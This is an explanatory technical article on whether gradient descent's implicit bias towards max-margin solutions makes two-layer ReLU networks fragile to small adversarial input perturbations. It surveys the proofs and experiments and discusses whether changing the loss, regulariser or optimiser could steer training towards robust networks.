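# Can gradient descent be steered towards robust neural networks by changing the loss, the regulariser or the optimiser?

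## What implicit bias and adversarial robustness mean

The implicit bias of a training method is its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone alters the input slightly to cause an error. Researchers began studying implicit bias mainly to explain why neural networks do so well on data outside the training set. Adversarial robustness drew wide attention after Christian Szegedy and colleagues observed in 2013 that very small changes to an input can alter a trained network's prediction. The two subjects are connected because networks that fit a dataset perfectly may differ in how easily a small change fools them, so the implicit bias of training can affect robustness.

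Suppose a network is trained on n examples, each an input xᵢ (a list of d numbers, such as pixel brightnesses) with a label yᵢ of +1 or −1. Networks in practical use often have far more parameters than there are examples, so countless parameter settings classify all n correctly. The resulting networks can disagree on all other inputs, including those right beside the training points, and the training objective doesn't rank them. Training still ends at one of these settings, and the choice is far from arbitrary. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys what theorists can prove about that choice. It suggests that one consequence is that gradient methods tend to find networks that small input perturbations fool, even in cases where robust ones exist.

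### The network, the loss and the training method

The simplest network that shows the problem is a two-layer ReLU network:

N(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₖσ(wₖ·x + bₖ), where σ(z) = max(0, z).

Each of the k terms is a neuron with a weight vector w, a bias b that shifts its threshold, and an output weight v. A neuron is inactive, and contributes nothing, when w·x + b is negative. The sign of N(x) is the network's prediction. The output margin on example i is yᵢN(xᵢ), which is positive when the prediction is correct. The parameter vector θ contains all the weights and biases.

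Training lowers a loss, the sum over the examples of a function of the output margin q. The exponential loss is e^(−q) and the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−q)). For large q the two are nearly equal. Gradient descent repeats the update θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the total loss and η the step size. Gradient flow is the same process with infinitely small steps, and many proofs use it because a smooth path is easier to analyse than a sequence of discrete steps.

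Much of the theory also relies on homogeneity. A network is homogeneous if multiplying every parameter by c > 0 always multiplies the output by a fixed power of c, written c^L. For the two-layer network, this factor is c². For a deep ReLU network without biases, L is the number of layers. Biases in the first layer preserve homogeneity, but biases in later layers break it, as do residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Rescaling the parameters of a homogeneous network never changes the sign of its output, so the direction θ/‖θ‖ alone determines how the network classifies every input, and therefore how robust it is.

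### Where gradient descent goes on separable data

A linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x. If some w classifies every example correctly, doubling w doubles every output margin and lowers the loss. Repeated doubling brings the loss closer to zero without reaching it, so the loss has no finite minimiser and gradient descent makes the weights grow without bound.

Growth alone would not require the direction of w to settle anywhere in particular, since any separating direction can take the loss to zero. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that it does settle, from any starting point and with any sufficiently small fixed step. The limit is the direction of the ℓ2 max-margin classifier, which solves

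minimise ‖w‖₂ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

This is the separating plane with the largest Euclidean distance to the nearest example. The loss includes neither the norm nor the constraint.

The cause is the exponential tail of the loss. Each example's contribution to the gradient is scaled by a factor of roughly e^(−q), where q is its output margin. This factor is about 2.7 times as large for an example with a margin of 1 as for one with a margin of 2. If w grows tenfold, the margins become 10 and 20, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. As w keeps growing, the examples nearest the boundary supply almost all of the gradient, and w approaches a weighted sum of those examples with non-negative coefficients, which is the form of the max-margin solution. The starting point of training becomes negligible because everything added later is so much larger.

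The weight vector turns towards the max-margin direction very slowly. After t steps, the loss falls like 1/t, but the gap between the two directions typically shrinks only like 1/log t, so halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly lengthening the weight vector while slowly rotating it. Real training runs stop long before the limit, and Vardi cautions that the initial weights can matter a good deal at a finite stopping time.

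### The same result for networks

For a homogeneous network the corresponding max-margin problem is in terms of all the parameters at once:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, linked gradient flow to this problem. Their theorem applies once the total loss drops below a threshold, which is 1 for the exponential loss and ln 2 for the logistic loss. A single misclassified example would contribute at least that much, so below the threshold every training example is classified correctly. After that, the norm of the parameters grows without bound, and a smoothed version of the normalised margin (the smallest output margin divided by ‖θ‖^L) never decreases. Every limit point of the parameters' direction is the direction of a KKT point of the problem above.

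That left open whether the parameters might circle forever between several directions, and Lyu and Li gave a smooth homogeneous function on which gradient flow does this. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for homogeneous networks built from the usual linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers. They proved that the path of θ/‖θ‖ has finite length, so θ/‖θ‖ must converge. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, extended the whole result to many networks with residual connections or non-homogeneous activation functions. For the extension to hold, the departure from homogeneity has to grow more slowly than the output, and training has to reach a lower loss first.

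A KKT point (after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker) is one that meets the first-order conditions for solving a constrained problem. Here the conditions are that every output margin is at least 1 and that

θ = λ₁y₁∇N(x₁) + … + λₙyₙ∇N(xₙ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters and λᵢ is zero for each example whose margin exceeds 1. As in the linear case, only the examples with the smallest margin shape the solution. For a linear classifier the problem is convex, and a KKT point is the optimum. For a ReLU network it need not be, much as a point of zero gradient need not be a minimum.

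Gradient descent provably maximises the margin for linear classifiers, but not always for ReLU networks. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives a counterexample with two inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled +1, and a network of two neurons without biases. At the start, the first neuron is active on both inputs and has a positive output weight, while the second is active on neither. The second neuron receives no gradient, so it never changes. The first neuron's weight vector grows and turns towards (0, 1), halfway between the inputs. Rescaled so that both output margins equal 1, the limit is w₁ = (0, 2) and v₁ = 2, with zeros for the second neuron, which gives a squared norm of 4 + 4 = 8. If each neuron were active on a different input, the network could achieve the same margins with a squared norm of about 3.9. The limit is not a local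 optimum either, because making the second neuron slightly active already reduces the norm. Standard random initialisation produces such a start with constant probability, and the gap in norm can be made arbitrarily large by choosing inputs that point in more nearly opposite directions.

### Perturbations and how to measure their size

An adversarial perturbation is a small input change chosen to make a classifier err. Its size is commonly measured by the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the entries' absolute values), the ℓ2 norm (Euclidean length) or the ℓ∞ norm (the largest absolute entry). These norms can give very different sizes for the same change. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Shifting every number by 8/255, which is barely visible, produces a change with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03, an ℓ2 norm of 1.7 and an ℓ1 norm of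 96. Changing a single number by 0.5 produces a change of size 0.5 in all three norms. The usual test sizes on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, and *VanillaBench* (2026) uses both to compare models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard.

The robust radius of an input is the largest perturbation size, in a stated norm, that cannot change the network's answer. For a correctly classified input, it is the distance to the decision boundary, where the answer changes. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a stated size. A network with higher clean accuracy can have lower robust accuracy. Among the RobustBench entries that *Auto-ART* (2026) lists for ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, one network has 93.69% clean and 63.89% robust accuracy, and another has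 88.74% and 66.10%.

Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers use certified bounds to estimate robust accuracy from below and attacks to estimate it from above. A certified bound proves that no perturbation up to some size changes the answer. In the simplest kind, if the output can change by at most K per unit of ℓ2 distance, an output margin of m guarantees a robust radius of at least m/K. An attack searches for a harmful perturbation and can overstate robustness because it may miss one that exists.

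The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It holds the parameters fixed and repeatedly changes the input, each time taking a step that raises the loss and then bringing the perturbation back within the permitted size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and the choice of loss. They proposed AutoAttack, which combines two PGD variants that set their own step size with two attacks of other kinds, one of which needs no gradients. They tested it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 models the drop was more than 10%. AutoAttack has since become the accepted benchmark, though Croce and Hein proposed it only as a minimum test.

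Many of those inflated figures came from gradient masking, where a network appears robust because attacks miss perturbations that still exist. The network's gradient at the input is zero, random or misleading, so attacks that follow it fail. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. They also listed warning signs, such as an attack without access to gradients doing better than one with access, or an attack with no size limit still failing on some inputs. Masking persists, and *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) lists it among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective but later breaks.

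Masking can result from the scale of a classifier's outputs alone. Multiplying the outputs by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged but makes the loss so flat that its gradient rounds to zero in computer arithmetic. Croce and Hein found that PGD was useless against one CIFAR-10 defence for this reason, and that dividing the outputs by a constant gave a much more accurate measure of its robustness. Ordinary training on the logistic loss also inflates the outputs once every training example is classified correctly. Longer training may therefore make a network appear more robust under a weak attack even if its decision boundary has hardly moved.

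### Two meanings of margin

For a linear classifier, the ℓ2 distance from xᵢ to the boundary is yᵢ(w·xᵢ)/‖w‖₂, which is the output margin divided by the size of the parameters. Maximising one maximises the other, and the implicit bias of gradient descent is a bias towards ℓ2 robustness. (Perturbations in other norms call for other margins.)

The link between margin and robustness is weaker in a network. Lyu and Li point out that, for fully connected ReLU networks, the normalised margin is a lower bound on the ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary. This does not rule out a network with a small normalised margin and a large distance. In their experiments, longer training noticeably improved ℓ2 robustness.

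An example dataset has 100 inputs in 100 dimensions, where input i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The first fifty inputs have label +1 and the rest have label −1. One network uses two neurons, one that sums the first fifty coordinates and one that sums the last fifty, and outputs the difference. Another gives each input i its own neuron, which fires only when coordinate i exceeds ½. Both networks can output every label exactly. When each neuron's weights are balanced between the layers to minimise their norm, the two networks compare as follows.

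| | Two shared neurons | One neuron per input |
|---|---|---|
| Squared parameter norm | 28 | 447 |
| Normalised margin | 0.035 | 0.0022 |
| ℓ2 robust radius | 0.1 | at least 0.5 |

The shared network has sixteen times the normalised margin of the second network but at most a fifth of its robust radius. Sharing a neuron among fifty examples keeps the parameters smaller, but it also lets changes of 0.01 in each coordinate add up until the answer flips. Such a change doesn't affect the second network's output, because no coordinate crosses its threshold, but this network needs far larger parameters. Margin and robustness also conflict beyond hand-built examples. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that on some datasets every KKT point of the max-margin problem is a fragile network, although robust networks exist.

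## How plain gradient descent arrives at a non-robust network

Vardi and colleagues introduce their theorem with a dataset simple enough to work through by hand. It has d inputs in d dimensions, where d is even. Input i has √d in position i and zeros elsewhere. The first half of the inputs are labelled +1 and the rest −1. At d = 100, this is the dataset from the end of the previous section with every input ten times as long, so every robust radius is also ten times as large. Any two inputs are √(2d) apart, so if two inputs have opposite labels, no classifier can have a robust radius above half that distance, about 0.71√d, on both.

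### Three networks that fit the same data

Each of the following networks outputs exactly 1 on the inputs labelled +1 and exactly −1 on the others.

The thresholded network, introduced earlier, has one neuron for each input. Neuron i multiplies coordinate i by 2/√d and subtracts 1, so it is active only when that coordinate exceeds √d/2. On input i, a perturbation shorter than √d/2 cannot switch neuron i off or any other neuron on, so the network is robust to perturbations shorter than 5 at d = 100 and shorter than 50 at d = 10,000.

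The zero-bias network keeps the same directions but halves the weights to 1/√d and removes the biases. Neuron i still outputs 1 on input i and the others still output 0, but the others are now exactly at their thresholds, so any rise in their coordinates switches them on. For an input labelled +1, raising each of the d/2 coordinates that belong to the other class by 4/√d makes each of their neurons output 4/d. Together they contribute −2, and the network's output drops from 1 to −1. This perturbation has length √(d/2) · 4/√d = 2√2, or about 2.8, for every d, and about half of it is enough to change the answer.

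The class-average network is the earlier network with two shared neurons, except that each neuron now divides the sum of its class's coordinates by √d. Each neuron's weight vector points along the average input of its class. An attack on an input labelled +1 can lower every class +1 coordinate by s and raise every class −1 coordinate by s. The class +1 neuron's output then falls by (d/2) · s/√d = s√d/2 and the other neuron's rises by the same amount, so the network's output drops from 1 to 1 − s√d. The perturbation also has length s√d, because it changes d coordinates by s each. The predicted label therefore flips once the length exceeds 1, whatever d is. No shorter perturbation can flip it, because the output falls by at most 1 per unit of distance. At d = 10,000, the attack changes each coordinate by about 0.01, while the input's only non-zero entry is 100.

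*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) derives a general formula that agrees with this. For K orthogonal patterns of length 1, the class-average classifier fails at perturbations slightly longer than 1/√K. If K = d and the inputs are √d times as long, this threshold becomes 1.

| ℓ2 robust radius | d = 100 | d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for any classifier | 7.1 | 70.7 |
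| Thresholded network | 5 | 50 |
| Zero-bias network | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Class-average network | 1 | 1 |

### Every KKT point is fragile

Of these three networks, margin maximisation favours the class-average one because it has the smallest parameters. Gradient flow is only guaranteed to reach a KKT point, which need not be this network, but Vardi and colleagues proved that no KKT point is robust when the data are nearly orthogonal.

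Let m be the number of training inputs, each of length √d. Let p be the largest absolute inner product between two of them, and c the share of examples in the smaller class. If

m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)),

then for every two-layer ReLU network at a KKT point there is a vector

z = η(y₁x₁ + … + yₘxₘ), with η > 0 and ‖z‖ = O(√(d/(c²m))),

that changes the network's answer on every training example. (The O hides a constant factor.) Subtracting z from any input labelled +1 brings the output to −1 or lower, and adding z to any input labelled −1 brings it to 1 or higher. Yet the same data always allow a robust network. Vardi and colleagues built one with a thresholded neuron for each input, and under the limit on m it withstands every perturbation up to √d/8.

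The length of z depends on how many examples the limit allows. Exactly orthogonal inputs have p = 0, so m can be about a third of d, and the length of z then stays bounded as d grows. The worked example has m = d, which is somewhat over the limit. Up to logarithmic factors, inputs in random directions have inner products of order √d, so the limit allows about √d examples and z has a length of about d^¼, which is still far below √d when d is large.

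The vector z also accounts for two effects that researchers had observed in practice. The first is the universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that fools a network on many inputs at once. Here z is the same for every input, up to its sign. The second is transferability, where a perturbation made for one network also fools others trained separately. An attacker can find the direction of z from the training data without access to the network.

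The theorem holds for any width and for any starting point from which gradient flow reaches a low enough loss. Widening the network or changing its initial weights therefore does not solve the problem in this setting.

### Why the proof works

The KKT conditions restrict each neuron separately. Suppose for simplicity that every output weight v is 1 or −1. A neuron's weight vector and bias then have the form

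w = v(a₁y₁x₁ + … + aₘyₘxₘ) and b = v(a₁y₁ + … + aₘyₘ),

where every aᵢ ≥ 0, and aᵢ is zero if the neuron is inactive on example i. The same coefficients appear in both formulas, and this is what excludes the thresholded network. Its neuron for input i has w = (2/d)xᵢ, which requires a coefficient of 2/d on that input and zero on all the others. The bias would then have to be 2/d, but the threshold needs a bias of −1.

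A neuron with v = 1 adds up inputs labelled +1 and subtracts inputs labelled −1, while a neuron with v = −1 does the opposite. Since the inputs are nearly orthogonal, a step along z moves all neurons with the same v in the same direction. The proof for an input x labelled +1 has three steps.

1. The output at x is exactly 1. If it were larger, x would have a coefficient of zero everywhere, and its output could come only from small inner products with other examples. Some other example would then need a coefficient so large that its own margin exceeded 1, which is a contradiction, because examples with a margin above 1 have no coefficient at all.
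2. Moving from x to x − z lowers w·x + b for every neuron with v = 1, so the positive part of the output can't grow.
3. The same move raises w·x + b for every neuron with v = −1. Some of these neurons may be inactive at x, but the KKT conditions bound how far they are below their thresholds, and a short first stretch of z brings them all up to it. The remainder of z raises their total output by at least 2. These neurons can't be too insensitive for this, since they also have to produce −1 on the inputs labelled −1.

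The output therefore falls from 1 to −1 or lower.

A small adjustment turns the class-average network into a KKT point of the worked example. Each neuron now weights the coordinates of its own class by 3/(4√d) and those of the other class by −1/(4√d), and has a bias of ¼. It outputs ¾ + ¼ = 1 on its own class and −¼ + ¼ = 0 on the other. The network satisfies all the KKT conditions once its weights are balanced between the two layers, and its robust radius is still exactly 1.

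### Beyond the limit on the number of examples

The limit on m is severe for realistic sizes. At d = 1,000, random inputs of length √d have inner products with magnitudes of around 30, and the largest among a handful of inputs is nearer 60, so the inequality allows only about five examples.

Vardi and colleagues therefore also tested much larger datasets. They drew random inputs in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, gave them random labels, and trained networks of width 1,000 on up to d^1.5 examples (about 31,600 at d = 1,000). To get close to a KKT point, they multiplied the step size by 1.1 every 100 iterations and stopped only when the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. They counted an example as on the margin if its output margin was within 10% of the smallest, and moved every such example along the direction of z. In every configuration, a perturbation much shorter than √d changed the network's answers on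 all of these examples. They made up at least 92% of the training set, so one small vector changed the answers on nearly the whole dataset. With as many examples as dimensions, varying the width from 100 to 8,000 barely changed the length required.

Vardi and colleagues also proved a version of the theorem for datasets of any size, which limits only the number of examples on the margin. That version doesn't cover these experiments either, because nearly all the examples were on the margin. The results support their conjecture that the limit comes from the method of proof and that networks are fragile well beyond it. But the networks could only memorise the random labels, and the experiments tested them on their training inputs, so the results might differ for networks that learn something useful.

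### Accurate on new inputs, and still fragile

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) addressed both points with data that form k clusters. Each cluster has a label and a centre of length √d, and its examples are the centre plus Gaussian noise. The centres are nearly orthogonal, so clusters with different labels are far apart. Frei and colleagues wanted this separation because if inputs with opposite labels were close together, no classifier could be robust, however it was trained.

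They proved that, with high probability, every KKT point classifies new examples accurately once the training set has at least k(ln d)² examples, which is roughly enough to include every cluster. But a perturbation of length O(√(d/(c²k))), where c is the share of clusters in the smaller class, changes the network's classification of almost all new examples. The perturbation points along the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. A network with one thresholded neuron per cluster is just as accurate and withstands perturbations of length up to √d/8. The theorem applies as long as the number of examples grows no faster than some power of d, and within that range collecting more data doesn't help.

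The network is accurate and fragile for the same reason. At a KKT point, neurons with positive output weights have a large component along every positive cluster, and neurons with negative output weights have one along every negative cluster. The network therefore classifies a new example from any cluster correctly. But its output near that example also responds to movement along all k centres, much like a linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of the labelled centres divided by d. That classifier outputs about ±1 on each cluster and its weight vector has length √(k/d), so a perturbation of length about √(d/k) flips its answer. The thresholded network responds to only one centre near each example, as does the far cruder method of copying the label of the nearest training example. Frei and colleagues point out that when the clusters are tight, fooling the cruder method takes a perturbation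 of order √d, which makes it more robust than the trained network.

The gap in robustness between the two networks grows like √k, where k is the number of clusters, so it is large only when each class contains many distinct patterns. For 25 tight, orthogonal clusters at d = 10,000, the class-average network has a robust radius of about 20 and the thresholded network about 50. The theorem's conditions keep k fairly small. At this d, they allow 26 clusters if the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1/√d. If the standard deviation is 1, even two clusters require a d of at least about 1.4 million. The conditions also imply that a linear classifier can separate the data, although Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result holds without this property.

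### Feature averaging in finite time

Results about KKT points describe the limit of infinitely long training. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved that a network can approach its limit as slowly as a linear classifier does. They considered a network of two neurons with fixed output weights, trained on two inputs, −1 and +1. Each class has only one pattern, so averaging does no harm, and gradient flow reaches the most robust boundary, at 0. Gradient descent converges to the same boundary, but after t steps the distance from 0 has shrunk only like 1/ln t. The boundary lies at (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂), where w₁ and w₂ are the neurons' input weights and b₁ and b₂ are their biases. The numerator converges to a constant that depends on the initial parameters and is nonzero for almost every start, while the denominator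 grows only like ln t. A network can therefore be less robust when training stops than it would be in the limit.

Min and Vidal conjectured that, in the clustered setting, a sufficiently wide ReLU network trained from small random weights ends up close to a multiple of the class-average network. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Feature Averaging* for gradient descent with a finite number of steps. They call a solution feature averaging if each neuron responds to the average of several distinct patterns of a class. The alternative is feature decoupling, where each neuron responds to only one pattern, as in the thresholded network.

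In their theorem, all neurons with a positive output weight end up with nearly the same weight vector, a multiple of the sum of the positive cluster centres. The same holds for neurons with a negative output weight and the negative clusters, and the biases stay small. This takes on the order of 1/η steps, where η is the step size, and lasts for a time exponential in roughly √k. Throughout that period, the network is almost perfectly accurate on new examples, but its robust accuracy at a radius of order √(d/k) is almost zero.

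The first steps of training may explain this. With tiny initial weights, the outputs are all close to zero, so every example counts about equally in the gradient. Each neuron starts out active on some examples from almost every cluster, because the noise within a cluster is as large as its centre. Gradient descent therefore moves a neuron with a positive output weight towards nearly all the positive clusters at once and away from the negative ones. The neuron soon becomes active on all the positive clusters and inactive on the rest. From then on, any positive cluster with a smaller output margin has a larger loss, and hence a larger gradient, which evens out the margins. Nothing pushes different neurons towards different clusters, since the average already fits all the labels.

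Li and colleagues make strong assumptions. They require exactly orthogonal centres, classes with similar numbers of clusters, very small initial weights and steps, and a second layer that stays fixed. Min and Vidal's conjecture was for networks that train both layers, so Li and colleagues settled it in a slightly different setting. They also need d to be at least of order k¹⁰, which is ten billion dimensions for ten clusters, ignoring the constant factor.

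Averaging doesn't seem to depend on such extremes. Li and colleagues observed it with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, after 100 steps on 1,000 examples. They also took an 18-layer image network already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its final layer with a two-layer ReLU network, and trained only the new part to separate the ten classes into two groups of five. The new part's weight vectors aligned about equally with the typical features of all five classes in their own group. This is weaker evidence about full-scale training than it may appear, because the pre-trained layers had probably sorted the images into well-separated clusters, much as the theory assumes.

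### Deeper networks and other data

The theorems above all concern two-layer networks. Vardi and colleagues listed deeper ReLU networks as an open question, which has been only partly answered since. Cai and colleagues proved a convergence result for many deep networks, but it doesn't establish whether the KKT points of those networks are fragile. The argument from single neurons doesn't carry over directly, because a neuron in a deeper layer combines the outputs of other neurons instead of training inputs.

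*Neural Collapse Under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min et al., 2025) analysed two-layer networks on a different kind of data, orthogonally separable inputs, where inputs with the same label have positive inner products and inputs with different labels don't. It proved that training leads to neural collapse, in which the hidden layer's responses to a class become nearly identical. This resembles feature averaging in that both lose the distinctions within a class, but the proof does not cover robustness.

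### Other explanations of adversarial examples

In the clustered setting, a robust network exists, the trained network has enough neurons to represent it, and data are plentiful, so implicit bias alone can produce fragile networks. How much it contributes to the fragility of real image classifiers is unknown. Researchers have proposed several other causes, some of which would limit how much changing the training method can help.

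The training data may make networks fragile. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that images contain patterns that predict the label well but that people can't see, so a network that uses them is both accurate and easy to fool. They trained networks on adversarially perturbed images, each labelled with the class that the perturbation was aimed at, and the networks did well on ordinary test images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) recounts that this worked even when the visible content of the images consistently pointed to a different class. If these patterns are the main cause of fragility, a different loss or optimiser may achieve little when training uses only unperturbed images, because the patterns still help the network fit them. The training images would have to change so that the patterns no longer reliably predict the label, and this would probably lower accuracy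 on unperturbed images.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* also describes "adversarial bugs", which are adversarial examples that don't use such patterns. They result from where the decision boundary lies, so choosing a better network among equally accurate ones could in principle remove them. Feature averaging complicates the distinction, because each cluster centre is a robust pattern by itself and the fragility appears only when a neuron combines many of them. Li and colleagues conjecture that real networks combine the recognisable parts of an object in a similar way. If so, training would create some of the fragile patterns.

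A shortage of data would also limit steering. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites a 2018 proof by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues that robust classification can require far more examples than accurate classification. In their Gaussian model, the number of examples needed for robustness grows at least as fast as √d, where d is the input dimension. With too few examples, a training method might produce a network that is robust on its training inputs but not on new ones.

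Robustness also depends on a network's size. As Frei and colleagues summarise it, Sébastien Bubeck and co-authors proved in 2021 that, under certain assumptions, a network with too few parameters can't fit its training data without being very sensitive to its input. In the worked example at d = 100, the thresholded network uses 100 neurons and the class-average network uses two. Steering gradient descent can't find a robust network if the architecture is too small to represent one. But a large network isn't enough to ensure robustness, because the fragility theorems hold at every width.

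Networks may also be fragile before training begins. Several groups proved that small perturbations fool ReLU networks with random weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) extend these results to convolutional networks, long the standard for images. If trained networks inherit their fragility from initialisation, a training method has to remove it, and avoiding a harmful bias won't be enough. Vardi and colleagues and Frei and colleagues both reply that proofs about random weights don't explain why trained networks are fragile, because trained weights are not random.

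Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier argued that networks are fragile because they behave too much like linear functions, which lets many tiny changes across a high-dimensional input add up. The attack on the class-average network works this way, and the KKT analysis gives a reason why training would produce such a function. Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin disputed that linearity is a sufficient cause, and attributed adversarial examples to boundaries that tilt close to the data along directions in which the data hardly vary. On either account, a training method could help by producing a different boundary.

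Finally, Min and Vidal cite proofs that for some data distributions no robust classifier exists. No training method can help there.

### Which premises a remedy could break

Vardi and colleagues closed by asking "whether other optimization methods have different implicit bias which directs toward robust networks". The optimiser is only one of the premises on which the fragility results depend. Five of them are open to change:

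- The loss has an exponential tail. The theorems of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky rely on this, and without them there is no guarantee that training approaches a KKT point of the max-margin problem.
- Gradient descent works in ℓ2 geometry, so the max-margin problem minimises the ℓ2 norm of the parameters. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026), which analyses two widely used optimisers, states the problem for a general norm. In its KKT conditions, the weighted gradients add up to a (generalised) gradient of half the squared norm. This equals the parameter vector itself only in the ℓ2 case, so in other norms a neuron's weight vector need not be a weighted sum of training inputs.
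- The training inputs are unperturbed, so the margin constraints apply only at the inputs themselves. If they also covered every perturbation up to length 2, the class-average network in the worked example would violate them and the thresholded network, at d = 100, would still classify everything correctly.
- The labels are coarse. A label of +1 doesn't distinguish one positive cluster from another, and Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds a robust network in their setting if each example is labelled with its cluster.
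- The activation function is ReLU. A ReLU neuron without a bias responds to every input within 90 degrees of its weight vector, which makes it easy for one neuron to serve many clusters. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved that with a polynomial version of ReLU, gradient flow finds an optimally robust classifier for data in orthogonal clusters.

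## Changing the loss function

The loss affects gradient descent only through its slope. In a linear classifier, each step adds r(qᵢ)yᵢxᵢ, multiplied by the step size, to the weight vector for every example. Here qᵢ is the example's output margin and r(q) is the steepness of the loss at q, so r(qᵢ) determines how much the example counts. As the weight vector grows during training, all margins grow in proportion. The weight vector's limiting direction depends on how the ratio between the examples' values of r(qᵢ) then changes. The table gives this ratio for two examples, one with half the margin of the other.

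| Loss | Margins 1 and 2 | Margins 10 and 20 | Margins 100 and 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, e^(−q) | 2.7 | 22,000 | about 10⁴³ |
| Logistic, log(1 + e^(−q)) | 2.3 | 22,000 | about 10⁴³ |
| Polynomial, 1/q | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The first row shows the effect described earlier, in which the examples nearest the boundary end up with almost all the weight. The logistic loss has steepness e^(−q)/(1 + e^(−q)). The denominator approaches 1 as q grows, and by q = 10 the steepness differs from that of the exponential loss by less than 0.01%. Training with either loss converges to the max-margin direction, although the two treat examples differently early in training.

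Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that the loss's tail need not be exactly exponential. For linear classifiers and linear networks of any depth, the limit is the ℓ2 max-margin direction whenever the loss's steepness falls faster than every power of 1/q, provided that training converges in direction and some technical conditions hold. Swapping one such loss for another can therefore change only how fast training approaches that direction. With a fixed step size, the exponential tail has the best guaranteed rate, which is the slow 1/log t described earlier.

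### Polynomial tails

The constant 4 in the last row of the table means that examples always affect training, however large their margins are. Suppose a linear classifier is trained on a single example at (1, 0), labelled +1, and 1,000 copies of (0, −1), labelled −1. The output margins are then w₁ and w₂. The most robust boundary has w₁ = w₂ and lies 0.71 from both points.

Under the exponential loss, gradient flow from zero gives w₁ = ln(1 + t) and w₂ = ln(1 + 1,000t). Both weights grow without bound, but the gap between them never exceeds ln 1,000, about 6.9, so their ratio tends to 1. Under the loss 1/q, w₁ grows like (3t)^⅓ and w₂ like (3,000t)^⅓. The second weight stays ten times as large as the first, so the boundary ends up 0.995 from the thousand copies but only 0.10 from the single example.

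Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, proved the general version for linear classifiers. They compared gradient descent with the regularisation path, which consists of the weight vectors that minimise the loss subject to having length at most B, as B grows. For any convex loss that keeps decreasing towards zero, if either one settles on a direction, the other settles on the same direction. Exponential tails always lead to the max-margin direction. Polynomial tails also lead to a direction, but its margin can be poor. For the loss q^(−b), there are datasets of n examples on which the best possible margin is a constant but gradient descent ends with a margin of order n^(−1/(b+1)). With b = 1 and n = 10,000, that is about a hundredth. Ji and colleagues also built a loss, alternating between e^(−q) and 1/q, under which the direction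 never settles.

The damage is limited to a minority of the examples. *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data* (2020) shows that with a polynomial tail, most training examples still get a margin of the same order as the best possible one, where "most" can mean any fixed share below 100%. A heavier tail thus trades robustness on rare or difficult examples for robustness on common ones. This is worse for anyone who wants a guarantee on every input, at least in linear classifiers.

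Some work points the other way. *Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality* (2022) replaces the exponential terms in several kinds of classifier with polynomial ones and reports better robustness without adversarial training or an extra penalty. The main aim was to make predictions close to random guesses for inputs far from all the data. But the replacement also changes the gradients that an attack follows, so the robustness claim depends on how well the attack was adapted to this change. More recent theory mostly addresses other questions. *Multiclass Loss Geometry Matters for Generalization of Gradient Descent in Separable Classification* (2025), for instance, bounds the loss on new, unperturbed inputs for polynomial tails, but does not settle what happens to the distance to the boundary.

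### Losses with a finite minimum

Other losses don't reward ever larger margins. The square loss, (1 − q)², is lowest at q = 1 and penalises margins on either side. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − q), is zero for all q ≥ 1. Label smoothing replaces a label's 100% probability with a lower target. With a target of 95%, the logistic loss is lowest when the output margin is ln 19, or about 2.9.

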